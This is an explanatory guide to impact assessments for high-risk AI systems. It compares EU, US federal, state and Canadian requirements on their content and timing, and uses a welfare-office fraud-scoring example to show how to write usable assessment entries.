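# Impact assessments for high-risk AI systems: what they should cover each year and how they relate to NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001

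## What an AI impact assessment is and who carries it out

An AI impact assessment is a documented study of the effects that a particular use of an AI system may have on individuals, groups and society. The organisation that plans to use the system normally carries out the assessment before the system goes live and updates it while the system is in use. Governments ask for assessments mainly for high-risk systems, which are those that a law or policy singles out because they affect important decisions, rights or safety. US federal policy uses the term "high-impact" for much the same thing.

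Suppose a welfare office gets more benefit applications than its staff can check. It buys software that scores each application for the likelihood of error or fraud, and investigators start with the highest scores. An impact assessment of this system starts with how a high score affects an applicant, who might have to provide more documents or go three weeks without payment. The office then has to find out who wrongly gets a high score, whether people with irregular wages or poor English get one more often, and how applicants can contest it. It compares the results with the old way of picking cases, which also produced errors. It also records what it will do about the harms, such as continuing to pay applicants during an investigation. The international guidance, ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), covers similar topics, including the system's intended and unintended uses,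 its data and surroundings, the people affected, and the benefits and harms they can expect.

Anyone who has to produce an AI impact assessment faces three questions. The first is what it must cover and how often. The second is how it fits the published frameworks that many organisations already follow, chiefly the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI across a whole organisation. The third is whether it changes what anyone deploys.

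### What makes a system high-risk

Whether an AI system is high-risk depends mostly on its use and much less on the model. The European Commission gives the examples of systems that assess whether somebody can get a certain medical treatment, a job or a home loan. A decision like these, which has a legal or similarly important effect on a person, is called a consequential decision. The law firm Freshfields found that, across the Commission's newer examples, a listed use is high-risk where the AI materially influences such a decision. The EU's AI Act also treats AI as high-risk if it is a product that must pass an outside safety check, or a safety component of such a product, but a welfare office will seldom encounter this case.

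The same office might also license a general-purpose language model to draft leaflets, which nobody would call high-risk. If a manager then pastes application letters into the model and asks which applicants look dishonest, the model has not changed, but its use can now affect people's access to benefits.

Under EU law, who is responsible for this depends a good deal on how the vendor describes its product. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) focus on the "intended purpose", meaning the use that the vendor describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. If those documents present a product as suitable for almost anything and do not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the product as high-risk from the start. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not change this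 if the vendor's marketing promotes that use. If the vendor clearly and consistently rules out high-risk uses, an office that repurposes the product for one anyway can take on the vendor's legal duties in addition to its own. These guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

The US federal government uses a different test for its own agencies, set out in a memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). AI is high-impact, with or without human oversight, when an agency uses its output as "a principal basis" for deciding or doing something that affects people's rights or safety. The effect has to be legal or binding, or else material or significant. OMB adds in a footnote that AI can be used in a sensitive process without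 being a principal basis for the agency's final decision or action.

That leaves room for argument about the welfare software. An office could argue that an investigator, not the score, decides whether to refuse the benefit. The opposing argument is that the score is the only reason this applicant is investigated and the next one isn't, and that if payments stop in the meantime, the investigation is itself an action with a significant effect. The second argument seems stronger. OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses also supports it, because the list includes detecting fraud in government services. An official who wants to treat a listed use as ordinary has to justify it in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. But the presumption covers only AI that serves as a principal basis for a decision or action, so an office could still dispute whether it applies to the software.

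The federal requirement also applies only to systems that count as AI. OMB excludes software that only follows rules written by people, but includes any learning system, however simple. Including simple systems matters because consequential decisions often rely on plain statistical models. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) cites a health risk score at the US Department of Veterans Affairs that uses logistic regression, a decades-old technique. A welfare office that flags applicants with a hand-written checklist would be exempt, although a wrong flag would hurt the applicant just as much.

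### What it is not

Most large organisations already keep a register of risks, but it doesn't replace an AI impact assessment, which covers effects on people. An organisation's own risk assessment covers what could go wrong for the organisation, such as a lawsuit, a fine or bad press. Suppose its software wrongly flags an applicant, who borrows money to get through three unpaid weeks and never complains. The organisation loses nothing, so its register may not record the harm to her, which would be the main subject of an impact assessment. The two assessments are still connected, because ISO/IEC expects organisations to include what they learn about effects on people in their overall risk assessment.

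The title of an "AI risk assessment" does not reliably show whose risks it covers, so readers have to check the contents. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) puts bias and privacy risks in the same "risk assessment" as reputational risk to the organisation, and uses "impact assessment" for wider effects, such as those on equality, human rights and the environment. The legal scholar Mantelero (2024) points out in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* that EU digital law does not distinguish between the two terms, and he uses them interchangeably himself.

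OMB and Mantelero also differ on whether the organisation's gains belong in the same document. OMB wants the assessment to include expected benefits, costs and savings. Mantelero rejects a pure weighing of risks and benefits for the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), which the AI Act requires of some organisations. In his reading, economic interests are not on the same level as rights, although a right can still be restricted where that is necessary and proportionate. This affects whether the welfare office can defend wrongly flagging some applicants by pointing to the money it saved. The savings are at least part of the case under OMB's approach, while under Mantelero's they would be considered only at a late stage, if at all.

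An audit differs from an impact assessment mainly in timing and in who does it. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023) describes algorithmic audits as external scrutiny, usually of a system already in use, which can verify whether the system behaves as its developers claim. Some audits test inputs and outputs, while others check whether a team followed the required process. The people doing an impact assessment have to identify the possible harms themselves. The UK government (2021) called this kind of work open-ended and dependent on judgement about which risks to consider, and did not strictly require the people doing it to be independent. This is convenient, but a team that assesses its own project has an incentive to find it acceptable. OMB partly addresses this problem with a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system. The boundary between audits and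 impact assessments is loose in practice, and the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that an audit can form part of an impact assessment.

Technical staff are more likely to offer a model evaluation instead, which measures how well a model performs a set task, usually against a benchmark or a target fixed in advance. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* calls this performance testing and lists it separately from impact assessment. OMB also requires the two separately. Good test results are evidence for the impact assessment, which is mostly guesswork without them, but they cannot replace it. Mantelero gives the case of a health screening programme in which the AI works correctly but the diagnostic instruments around it are poor. The combination makes false alarms and missed cases worse, which testing the model alone would not show. He adds that a decision tool for public authorities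 can do more harm in a humanitarian emergency than in normal times, because its users are under stress and the data get worse.

The assessment most similar to a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU data protection law requires before high-risk processing of personal data. A welfare office in the EU, for example, will often need a DPIA for its scoring software. According to Mantelero, both assessments take place before use, address rights, are repeated over the system's life and require experts. But a FRIA has a wider scope, because it covers every right the system may affect, including equality and access to social assistance.

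During the drafting of the AI Act, opponents of the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) argued that the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) made it unnecessary, because a DPIA is already supposed to consider rights other than data protection. Mantelero replies that analysing an issue such as discrimination in data protection terms hides the assessor's reasons for a conclusion. He also finds that, in practice, DPIAs give other rights minimal attention. This second point carries more weight because it concerns how organisations carry out a duty they already have. Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, treats the DPIA, the ordinary risk and vulnerability assessment of an IT system and the AI-specific impact assessment as separate pieces of work. An organisation can still gather the facts once and use them in all three.

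### Provider and deployer

A high-risk system usually involves two organisations. The provider, usually called the "developer" in US state laws, builds the system or puts it on the market. The deployer uses the system in its own work. In the running example, a software company is the provider and the welfare office is the deployer. An office that builds its own tool is both provider and deployer.

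The deployer does most of the impact assessment. Article 27 of the AI Act requires the deployer to complete the FRIA before it puts the system to use, and OMB places the equivalent duty on the federal agency, whoever built the software. Mantelero's explanation is that each party should manage the risks it has the power to manage. The provider knows how it trained the model and can foresee the likely uses, but it cannot know that one district has many seasonal workers, or that local staff are six months behind and will accept whatever the software flags without checking it. The deployer knows those things or can find them out.

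But to assess the system, the office needs the vendor to tell it what the system is for, where it fails, what data went into it and how it performed in tests, preferably on people like the office's own applicants. OMB's memo encourages agencies to document most of this for the AI they buy, including where the data came from, and to test in real-world conditions. The vendor, in turn, needs to know who will use the system. Under the AI Act, it must take into account the knowledge and training it can expect of those users, and it may leave some remaining risks for a competent deployer to handle. If the vendor is wrong about who reads the scores, neither party is handling those risks.

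The AI Act requires providers to give deployers instructions that mention known or foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, and it lets deployers rely on assessments that the provider has already made. Mantelero finds these provisions for sharing information vague and poorly framed, and would have preferred a clear duty to disclose.

OMB plans for cases where the vendor keeps its model closed. The agency can query the service and study the outputs, which requires no trust in the vendor but shows only how the system handles the cases someone thought to try. Or the agency can give the vendor test data and get the results back, but then it has to trust that the vendor ran the test properly.

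A deployer therefore has good reason to ask the vendor for what it needs before signing the contract, while the vendor still wants the sale. But the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that US agencies and vendors struggle to work out when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should occur.

### Where the idea came from

Impact assessment is much older than AI. Public officials and social scientists developed it to anticipate how a policy or programme would affect health, incomes or the environment, and US federal law has required environmental impact statements since 1970. Privacy assessments followed in the mid-1990s. Companies also adopted human rights impact assessments for mines and other projects, but Mantelero observes that they mostly did so after something had gone wrong and were free to choose which recommendations to follow.

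Computer scientists and lawyers brought the idea to algorithms in the second half of the 2010s. In 2016, researchers on fairness in machine learning proposed a "social impact statement" for algorithms. The same year, the news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of racial bias in the errors of a risk score that US courts used for defendants awaiting trial. In 2017, the law professor Andrew Selbst proposed impact statements for predictive policing, modelled on environmental impact statements. In 2018, Dillon Reisman and colleagues at the AI Now Institute published a framework for public agencies called "algorithmic impact assessment".

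Friedler and Selbst trace a line from these proposals to the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and then to binding OMB memos under President Biden in 2024 and President Trump in 2025. Both memos require an impact assessment, though the second dropped much of the first one's language on equity. Sorelle Friedler helped write the 2016 statement and the Blueprint and contributed to the Biden memo, so their account may be generous in crediting their own circle. But anyone can confirm the continuity between the two memos by reading them.

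The European Parliament added the fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) to the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed without one. The Parliament wanted it for nearly all the high-risk uses that the Act lists, but the other institutions limited it mainly to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and certain uses in credit and insurance. The AI Act is one of several EU laws that require such an assessment. Chiara and Galli compare the FRIA with the data protection impact assessment (DPIA) and with the systemic risk assessment in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

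*Roles of Standardised Criteria in Assessing Societal Impact of AI* (Skoric et al., 2024) cites a 2023 review of 38 methods for AI impact assessment. Most of the methods examined effects on the people with a stake in the system, but they differed in how much detail they required and what they focused on. Some concentrated on bias in the data, and others on consultation or privacy. Two careful offices could therefore each complete an "AI impact assessment" of the same welfare software and produce quite different documents.

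## Which rules require an assessment, and how often

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring yearly AI impact assessments, but postponed its start and repealed it in May 2026, before anyone had to comply. Guides written before the repeal may still present it as coming law. Most of the remaining rules in the US, the EU and Canada either require a review when something changes or let the organisation choose its own schedule.

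### Colorado's 2024 act

The repealed act still matters because Connecticut has since adopted most of its list of what an assessment must contain. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to AI that made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. The decision could concern education, a job, a loan, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. A factor was substantial if AI generated it, it assisted in the decision and it could change the outcome. That included any prediction about a person that was used as "a basis" for the decision, an easier test to meet than the "principal basis" in US federal policy. The act would probably have applied to an employer whose recruiters read only the 50 CVs, out of 600, that the software ranked highest.

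The duty to assess fell on deployers doing business in Colorado. As far as the deployer knew the facts or could reasonably get them, each assessment had to include at least:

- the system's purpose, intended uses, setting and benefits
- any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination, and the steps taken to reduce them
- the categories of data that the system takes in, and the outputs it produces
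- the categories of data that the deployer used to customise the system, if it did so
- any metrics used to evaluate performance and known limitations
- what the deployer does to be open about the system, including whether it tells people that the system is in use
- monitoring and safeguards after deployment, including how the deployer oversees the system and deals with problems.

The second and fifth items are narrower than they look. The second covered only "algorithmic discrimination", which meant unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as age, race, disability or limited English. Software that wrongly rejected a fifth of good applicants in every group would have raised no issue under it. The fifth required deployers to report "any metrics" in use but did not require a particular test, so a deployer that had done little measurement could have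 submitted very few results.

A deployer had to complete an assessment at least once a year, and also within 90 days after an "intentional and substantial modification" became available, meaning a deliberate change that created a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of discrimination. Changes that a system made by continuing to learn did not count if the deployer had planned for them in its first assessment and the technical documentation covered them. After a modification, the assessment also had to explain how far the deployer's actual use matched the uses that the developer intended. A modified system could therefore operate for up to 90 days before anyone had to finish assessing it. Unlike the federal and EU rules, the act did not expressly require the first assessment to be complete before launch.

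The act also separately required the deployer to review each high-risk system at least annually to ensure that it was not causing algorithmic discrimination. The impact assessment could deal largely with foreseeable risks and planned safeguards, whereas this review concerned the system's actual effects on people. The act did not prescribe a method for the review. A deployer that discovered discrimination, through the review or otherwise, had at most 90 days to notify the state's attorney general.

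Several provisions reduced the paperwork. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment made for another law counted if it was reasonably similar in scope and effect. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt if they used the system as its developer intended, did not train it on their own data, and gave consumers access to any comparable assessment the developer had supplied. Developers had to give deployers the information needed for the assessment, as far as feasible, but could withhold trade secrets.

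Only the attorney general could enforce the act. The attorney general could demand an assessment, and the deployer would have had up to 90 days to hand it over. Assessments handed over this way were exempt from the state's open records law. Deployers had to keep their assessments for at least three years after they last used the system. A rejected applicant could not read the assessment, or sue under the act if the deployer didn't have one.

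### The lawsuit and the repeal

Colorado first set these duties to start on 1 February 2026, then delayed them to 30 June 2026. In the meantime, the AI company xAI sued in federal court to block enforcement. *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) reports that the attorney general then joined xAI in asking the court to pause enforcement. The court barred him from even opening an investigation into violations that occurred up to 14 days after it ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement law that the legislature passed in the same session.

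Governor Jared Polis signed that replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) notes that it removed the impact assessments, the risk assessment programmes and the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The new law covers automated technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. Companies must tell people in advance that they use it. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the decision and the technology's part in it within 30 days. The person can then ask the company to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a review by someone with the authority to overrule the software.

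The new law is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. As of May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, xAI had until 11 June to file a new request for an injunction, which could delay the law if granted. Companies should check the case's status before relying on the January date.

Supporters of the repeal shared concerns that Polis had raised when he signed the 2024 act. He said that it created a "complex compliance regime" and that the legislature should amend it, and he soon set up a working group to propose revisions. Industry also pushed hard for changes. The replacement passed both houses by an overwhelming majority, so its support extended beyond one party or company. Deployers could also fairly complain that they had to analyse the discrimination risks of software that their vendors understood far better, although the act asked only for information that deployers had or could reasonably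 get.

The 2024 act already required a notice before the decision, a statement of reasons, a chance to correct data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. The new law makes some of these requirements more precise, for instance by setting the 30-day deadline and describing what a meaningful review involves. Davis Wright Tremaine counts stronger consumer rights among the new law's gains, but consumers get much less in exchange for the lost assessments than a list of the law's rights suggests.

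The case against the repeal is that rejected applicants can't detect a pattern of discrimination on their own. Suppose hiring software rejects qualified people over 50 twice as often as qualified younger people. A 56-year-old applicant gets a notice, an explanation and perhaps a second look at her own file, but she can't see the pattern from any of these. The employer has the data to find it, and the old act would have required the employer to check every year. Under the new act, the employer can wait until somebody suspects discrimination and sues. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that existing discrimination law still applies in full, and that complying with the new act is no defence to a discrimination claim.

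How much Colorado lost depends on how well companies would have done the reviews and assessments, which nobody can measure because the act never took effect. Judging by the text alone, the yearly discrimination review looks like a bigger loss than the seven-item assessment, which a company could have completed without running any tests. The new law also excludes certain fraud-prevention uses, so software like the welfare office's may not be covered even by the new notice rules.

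### Connecticut and California

Connecticut added its version to its data privacy act through a 2025 amendment. The duty applies to companies that profile people in order to make decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. The duty covers only processing that begins on or after 1 August 2026. The required contents closely follow Colorado's seven items, including the metrics and the monitoring after deployment. Connecticut's assessment protects consumers more broadly, because it has to consider any heightened risk of harm to them, while Colorado's concentrated on discrimination.

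Unlike Colorado's law, the Connecticut amendment does not require assessments to be repeated yearly or set a deadline for updating them after a modification. The attorney general can ask to see an assessment, and an outdated one would look bad in an investigation, so there is still a reason to keep it current. The privacy act also does not apply to state bodies, such as a state welfare office.

California also uses privacy law. Rules its privacy regulator finalised in 2025 require businesses to assess the risks of certain processing of personal data before they begin it, including the use of automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. The business must describe the purpose and the data, set out the benefits and the likely harms to people's privacy, list its safeguards and record whether it will go ahead. It must review the assessment at least every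 three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. For processing already under way when the rules took effect in January 2026, it has until the end of 2027 to complete the first assessment.

California's filing dates don't require a business to carry out a new assessment every year. Businesses must report to the regulator by 1 April 2028 on the assessments they carried out in 2026 and 2027, and after that by 1 April following any year in which they carried one out. The filing is mainly a count of assessments, with an executive's signed statement that the business did them. Businesses submit the assessments themselves only if the regulator or the attorney general asks for them. A business that finished its only assessment in 2026 and changed nothing could therefore leave that assessment as it is until 2029.

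The same package of California rules gives people rights over automated decisions. Morrison Foerster finds that California lets people opt out before a decision, while rights under Colorado's new AI law mostly begin after a bad outcome. The two states' notice rules look much alike, but only California kept an assessment duty alongside them.

### US federal agencies

OMB's memo on federal use of AI, M-25-21, makes the impact assessment one of seven minimum practices for high-impact AI. The others are testing before deployment, ongoing monitoring, staff training, human oversight, appeals for people affected, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. OMB issued the memo on 3 April 2025 and gave agencies 365 days to document that they had implemented all seven. The memo does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the minimum practices.

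An agency has to complete the assessment before it deploys the system. The assessment itself also has seven required parts:

- the purpose and expected benefit, compared with how the agency does the job now and supported by metrics or qualitative analysis
- the quality of the data and whether the data and the model suit the purpose, including any information about legally protected groups
- the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned safeguards
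- a schedule and procedures for reassessment
- the costs and any expected savings
- the results of a review by somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system
- the signature of the official who accepts the risk.

The memo's list is more useful than Colorado's for making a decision. It requires the agency to consider the effects of not using AI as well as of using it, which matters where the existing process is slow or unfair. The reviewer's comments must reach the official who accepts the risk, and they stay in the file. If the system later cuts off payments to people who were entitled to them, an investigator can see what the reviewer warned about and who accepted the risk despite the warning. But agencies must describe legally protected groups in the data only "when applicable", and they decide for themselves how to measure unequal treatment.

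OMB requires agencies to update their assessments "periodically and throughout the AI's lifecycle, as appropriate", but does not set an interval in months. Each agency writes its own schedule and adds requirements for reassessment after a significant modification. A modification is significant if a change to the system, or to the conditions in which the agency uses it, alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. For example, moving a fraud score from one benefit to another would count even if the software stayed the same.

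The memo does set a yearly deadline for reviewing waivers. An agency's chief AI officer can waive one or more of the minimum practices for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days of granting it, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The officer cannot delegate this responsibility. Somewhat oddly, an agency that skips the impact assessment under a waiver has to revisit that choice every year, while an agency that completes one may choose a longer interval.

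Pilot programmes are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices as far as practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out. The memo does not define "limited" in months or in people, so a large agency might consider a two-year trial across three states limited, even though applicants in those states probably would not.

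An agency must safely stop using a high-impact system if the system does not comply or if the agency cannot adequately reduce its risks. This is a stronger consequence than anything in the state laws, but enforcement stays inside the executive branch. OMB can ask for evidence during its periodic reviews or at any other time. The memo states that it creates no rights for the public, so a claimant who believes an agency never did the assessment cannot sue under the memo to make it do one.

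### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 of the EU AI Act, which requires the FRIA, will apply from 2 December 2027, later than many organisations planned for. The Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready. The rules for AI in regulated products will not apply until August 2028, but Article 27 does not cover those systems. The duty to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) already applies.

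Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the whole act, shows the current text of Article 27. The article requires a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) from public bodies, and from private firms that provide public services, when they deploy AI for any high-risk use on the act's list except critical infrastructure. Any other company has to do a FRIA only if it uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses AI to rank job applicants therefore has to do a FRIA, but a private employer using the same software does not, even though the use is high-risk.

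Under Article 27, a welfare office would have to describe the process in which it uses the scores, and how long and how often it will use them. It would have to identify the groups of people likely to be affected and the specific harms they face, taking into account what the vendor has disclosed. It would also have to describe how staff oversee the system and what the office will do if the harms occur, including who is responsible and how people can complain. Article 27 does not require an account of benefits or costs, which OMB does. Nor does it require performance metrics, although an office could hardly judge the harm from wrong scores without knowing how often they occur.

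The office must complete the FRIA before it first uses the system. In similar cases it can rely on an earlier FRIA of its own or on the vendor's assessment. After that there is no fixed schedule, but the office must update the information if it "considers" that any of the listed elements has changed or is out of date. A new group of applicants or a new complaints procedure would be enough, even if the software stayed the same. The word "considers" weakens the rule, because an office that never checks for changes will never consider anything out of date.

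After finishing the assessment, the deployer must notify the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, and submit a completed template with the results. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, must produce that template and an automated tool. The template was not final by November 2026. The Commission invites comments on a draft questionnaire in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*. A deployer that wants to start now can work from the list in Article 27, which is law, and adjust the format later.

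The Omnibus also changed how the FRIA relates to the DPIA. The earlier text called for the FRIA to "complement" the DPIA. A deployer can now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA, or copy them into the FRIA, where they already meet one of the FRIA's requirements. This saves the deployer from describing the same software twice, but it is riskier for the analysis of harm, because Mantelero found that DPIAs in practice give minimal attention to rights other than data protection. Under that condition, a DPIA that covers only privacy would not be enough to assess the effect on an applicant's right to social assistance.

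Systems already in use get more time, and some may be exempt. The act will apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. The European Union explains that this rule applies to the type and model, not the individual copy. If a vendor sold the first copy of a credit-scoring product in 2027, a bank that buys the unchanged product in 2029 would seem not to need a FRIA. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design does not change. The text does not specify how an office that has already used a system for five years is supposed to assess it "prior to deploying" it.

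The penalties for skipping a FRIA are also unclear. The AI Act sets fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaching certain duties. Osborne Clarke's copy of the act shows that these include deployers' general duties in Article 26 but not the FRIA duty in Article 27. National governments have to set penalties for every infringement of the act, so the penalty for skipping a FRIA will depend on the country. The AI Office can fine companies for breaching any applicable provision, but it supervises only some systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so most welfare offices and banks will deal with a national authority.

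### Yearly deadlines and changes

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete an algorithmic impact assessment, a questionnaire that produces a score, before they put a system into use, and to publish the results. They must then review the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes. As in the US memo, the department sets the review interval.

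Colorado still has one yearly duty, in the rules under its privacy act. As adopted in 2023, they require companies that profile people for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects to review their data protection assessments at least annually. The review must include an updated evaluation of fairness and disparate impact, meaning worse results for a protected group. This is close to what the 2024 act would have required each year, although the privacy act does not cover job applicants or employees. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 26-189 does not specify how it interacts with the privacy act's rules on profiling.

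| Rule | Who must assess | First assessment | When to repeat it | Who enforces it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado SB 24-205 | Companies using AI in consequential decisions | No express duty to finish before launch | At least yearly, and within 90 days of a substantial modification | Attorney general | Repealed in May 2026; never took effect |
| Colorado privacy rules | Companies profiling consumers for significant decisions | Before processing | At least yearly | Attorney general and district attorneys | Adopted in 2023 |
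| Connecticut privacy act | Companies profiling consumers for significant decisions | For processing that begins from 1 August 2026 | No set interval | Attorney general | Applies |
| California privacy rules | Businesses whose processing poses significant privacy risks | Before processing; by the end of 2027 for older processing | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change | Privacy regulator and attorney general | Applies; first filings due April 2028 |
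| OMB memo M-25-21 | US federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before deployment | On the agency's own schedule, and after a significant modification | OMB and the agency's chief AI officer | Deadline for compliance passed in April 2026 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use | When the deployer considers that something has changed | National authorities, and the AI Office for some systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
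| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Before use | On a schedule, and when function or scope changes | The federal government, internally | Applies |

Of these rules, only Colorado's two set a yearly deadline for the assessment itself, and one of those no longer exists. Most of the rules let a company wait for a change before assessing a system again, so a company that assesses its systems every year is in most places doing more than the law requires.

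One reason to require assessments on fixed dates is that the rules differ on what counts as a change. Suppose that a factory closes and 900 people with irregular work histories apply to the welfare office within two months. The office's software has not changed, but it now scores many people unlike those in its test data. Colorado's 2024 act would not have treated this as a modification, because nobody deliberately changed the system, though the yearly assessment would eventually have come due. OMB's definition probably covers it, since the conditions of use have changed and the old test results could be misleading. Article 27 covers it too, but only once someone in the office notices that the applicants are different, whereas an assessment on a fixed date would happen even if nobody noticed.

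## Describing the system, the people affected and the possible harms

The written part of an assessment covers similar topics under most of the rules, though the details differ. One person can rarely write it alone, because it requires knowledge of the applicants, the office's daily work, the data and the software. Canadian federal departments use a questionnaire. Its guidance, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, tells them to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase, when the answers can still change the design. They complete it again before launch to check the answers against the system they built.

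Weak entries tend to be too vague to prove wrong. "The system will make our service more efficient", for example, could describe almost any software. A usable entry contains facts that a colleague, an auditor or an applicant's lawyer could check.

Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* contains real entries of both kinds. It assesses a machine learning model for employment insurance. The department has to recalculate a benefit when new information arrives about a claim. It gets about 300,000 of these recalculations a year, and more than 1.7 million came in during the pandemic. The model predicts whether each older recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that officers can work on the cases that matter and the programme can close the rest. The department used an older version of the questionnaire.

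### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

A welfare office should explain what its software does and where its use should end. For example, it could write: "Each morning the software ranks about 200 new housing benefit applications by the likelihood of an error in the amount claimed. Investigators check the top 20. Staff may not use the score to refuse a claim or to judge whether an applicant is honest." Giving the software's purpose as "improving the integrity of benefit payments" would explain neither. The limits on how staff use the score matter because a model trained to predict errors may be unable to distinguish a lie from a misread form.

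A broad description of a possible harm, such as "staff might misuse the score", is hard to act on. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends a "what-if" analysis that starts with a broad scenario and divides it into specific ones. For example, it divides AI in law enforcement into facial recognition, predictive policing and the evaluation of evidence.

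The welfare office could do the same with misuse. A caseworker might notice a high score in the file and treat the applicant's next phone call with suspicion. A manager might start using the scores for disability benefit, which has different rules and different applicants. The office can prevent the first by hiding scores from caseworkers, and the second by enabling the software only for housing benefit.

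### The decision and the weight of the output

Many assessments contain some version of "the software only supports staff, who make the final decision". This can be true but omit the decision the software does make, which in the welfare office is whom to investigate.

Canada's rules cover this case more clearly than the US federal memo's "principal basis" test does. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* lists launching an investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision in its own right. It also treats a decision as partly automated whenever an officer sees a score, a summary or a recommendation while making it. The Canadian rules also cover software that follows hand-written rules, if it replaces or assists human judgement.

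The team can find out how much staff rely on an output by watching them work. It should record what they see on the screen, how long they spend on each case, how often they override the output and whether they have to justify doing so. A usable entry might read: "The score determines which files investigators open. They see it before they read the application. In a four-week trial, they asked for more documents in 171 of 190 flagged cases and spent six minutes on each before asking."

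The Canadian employment insurance assessment describes its model as partial automation that supports an officer. That seems right for claims where the model predicts a change. But the programme can close claims where the model predicts no change, and an officer looks at those only in random spot checks or if the claimant inquires. The prediction seems to decide the outcome for most of these claimants, so the assessment should have described the two groups separately.

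### The present process and the alternatives

Mantelero wants the assessor to ask whether AI is needed at all, first after the general description of the system and again at the end, once the likely harms are clear, because an alternative without AI might achieve the same result at lower risk. As an example, he cites Canada's questionnaire, which covers non-automated alternatives and the consequences of not using the system.

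An organization can easily answer a question like this without having compared anything. Employment and Social Development Canada answered that it had considered non-automated processes, but did not name any. To explain why it preferred automation, it gave a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. It gave the same paragraph in answer to five other questions, including the one on public benefits.

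The welfare office would need to describe how it picks cases now and how that burdens people. It could write: "Investigators now pick about 40 applications a day to check, based on experience and tips from the public. We compared the software with checking everyone whose stated wages differ from tax records, and with rewriting question 14 on the form, which causes a third of the errors investigators find." If a better form prevents those errors, the office may need fewer investigations and perhaps no software.

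### Data and whether they suit the purpose

The main problem with the welfare office's records is that they contain errors only for people whom investigators chose to check. If investigators mostly checked seasonal workers, the records will show many errors by seasonal workers and few by anyone else, whatever the true rates are. A model trained on these records will direct investigators back to the same people. The statement "The model uses reliable data from official systems" may be accurate and still hide this problem.

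A usable entry would explain where the data came from and who is missing from them: "We trained the model on 50,000 investigations from 2019 to 2023. Investigators chose the cases, so we do not know the error rate among other applicants. Seasonal workers made up 22% of the investigations but only 9% of applicants. The data predate the 2024 change in the rent rules."

*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises the Canadian questionnaire for covering only the general type of training data. It finds that a completed assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews contains little discussion of why the tool might cause harm. Employment and Social Development Canada's entry also lacks detail about its data. It names the systems that supplied the data and the technique (a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees), but does not list which facts about a claimant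 the model uses. A June 2025 update to the questionnaire added more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts, and more space to explain the impacts, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

### Getting what the vendor withholds

A buyer will have more success asking for specific documents than for "all documentation". The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* suggests which documents a department should have ready for outside reviewers, including some from the companies that built the system. They include evidence of bias testing and information on the type of model, the other models the developer tried, performance results, limitations of use, the origin of the data and any licence restrictions.

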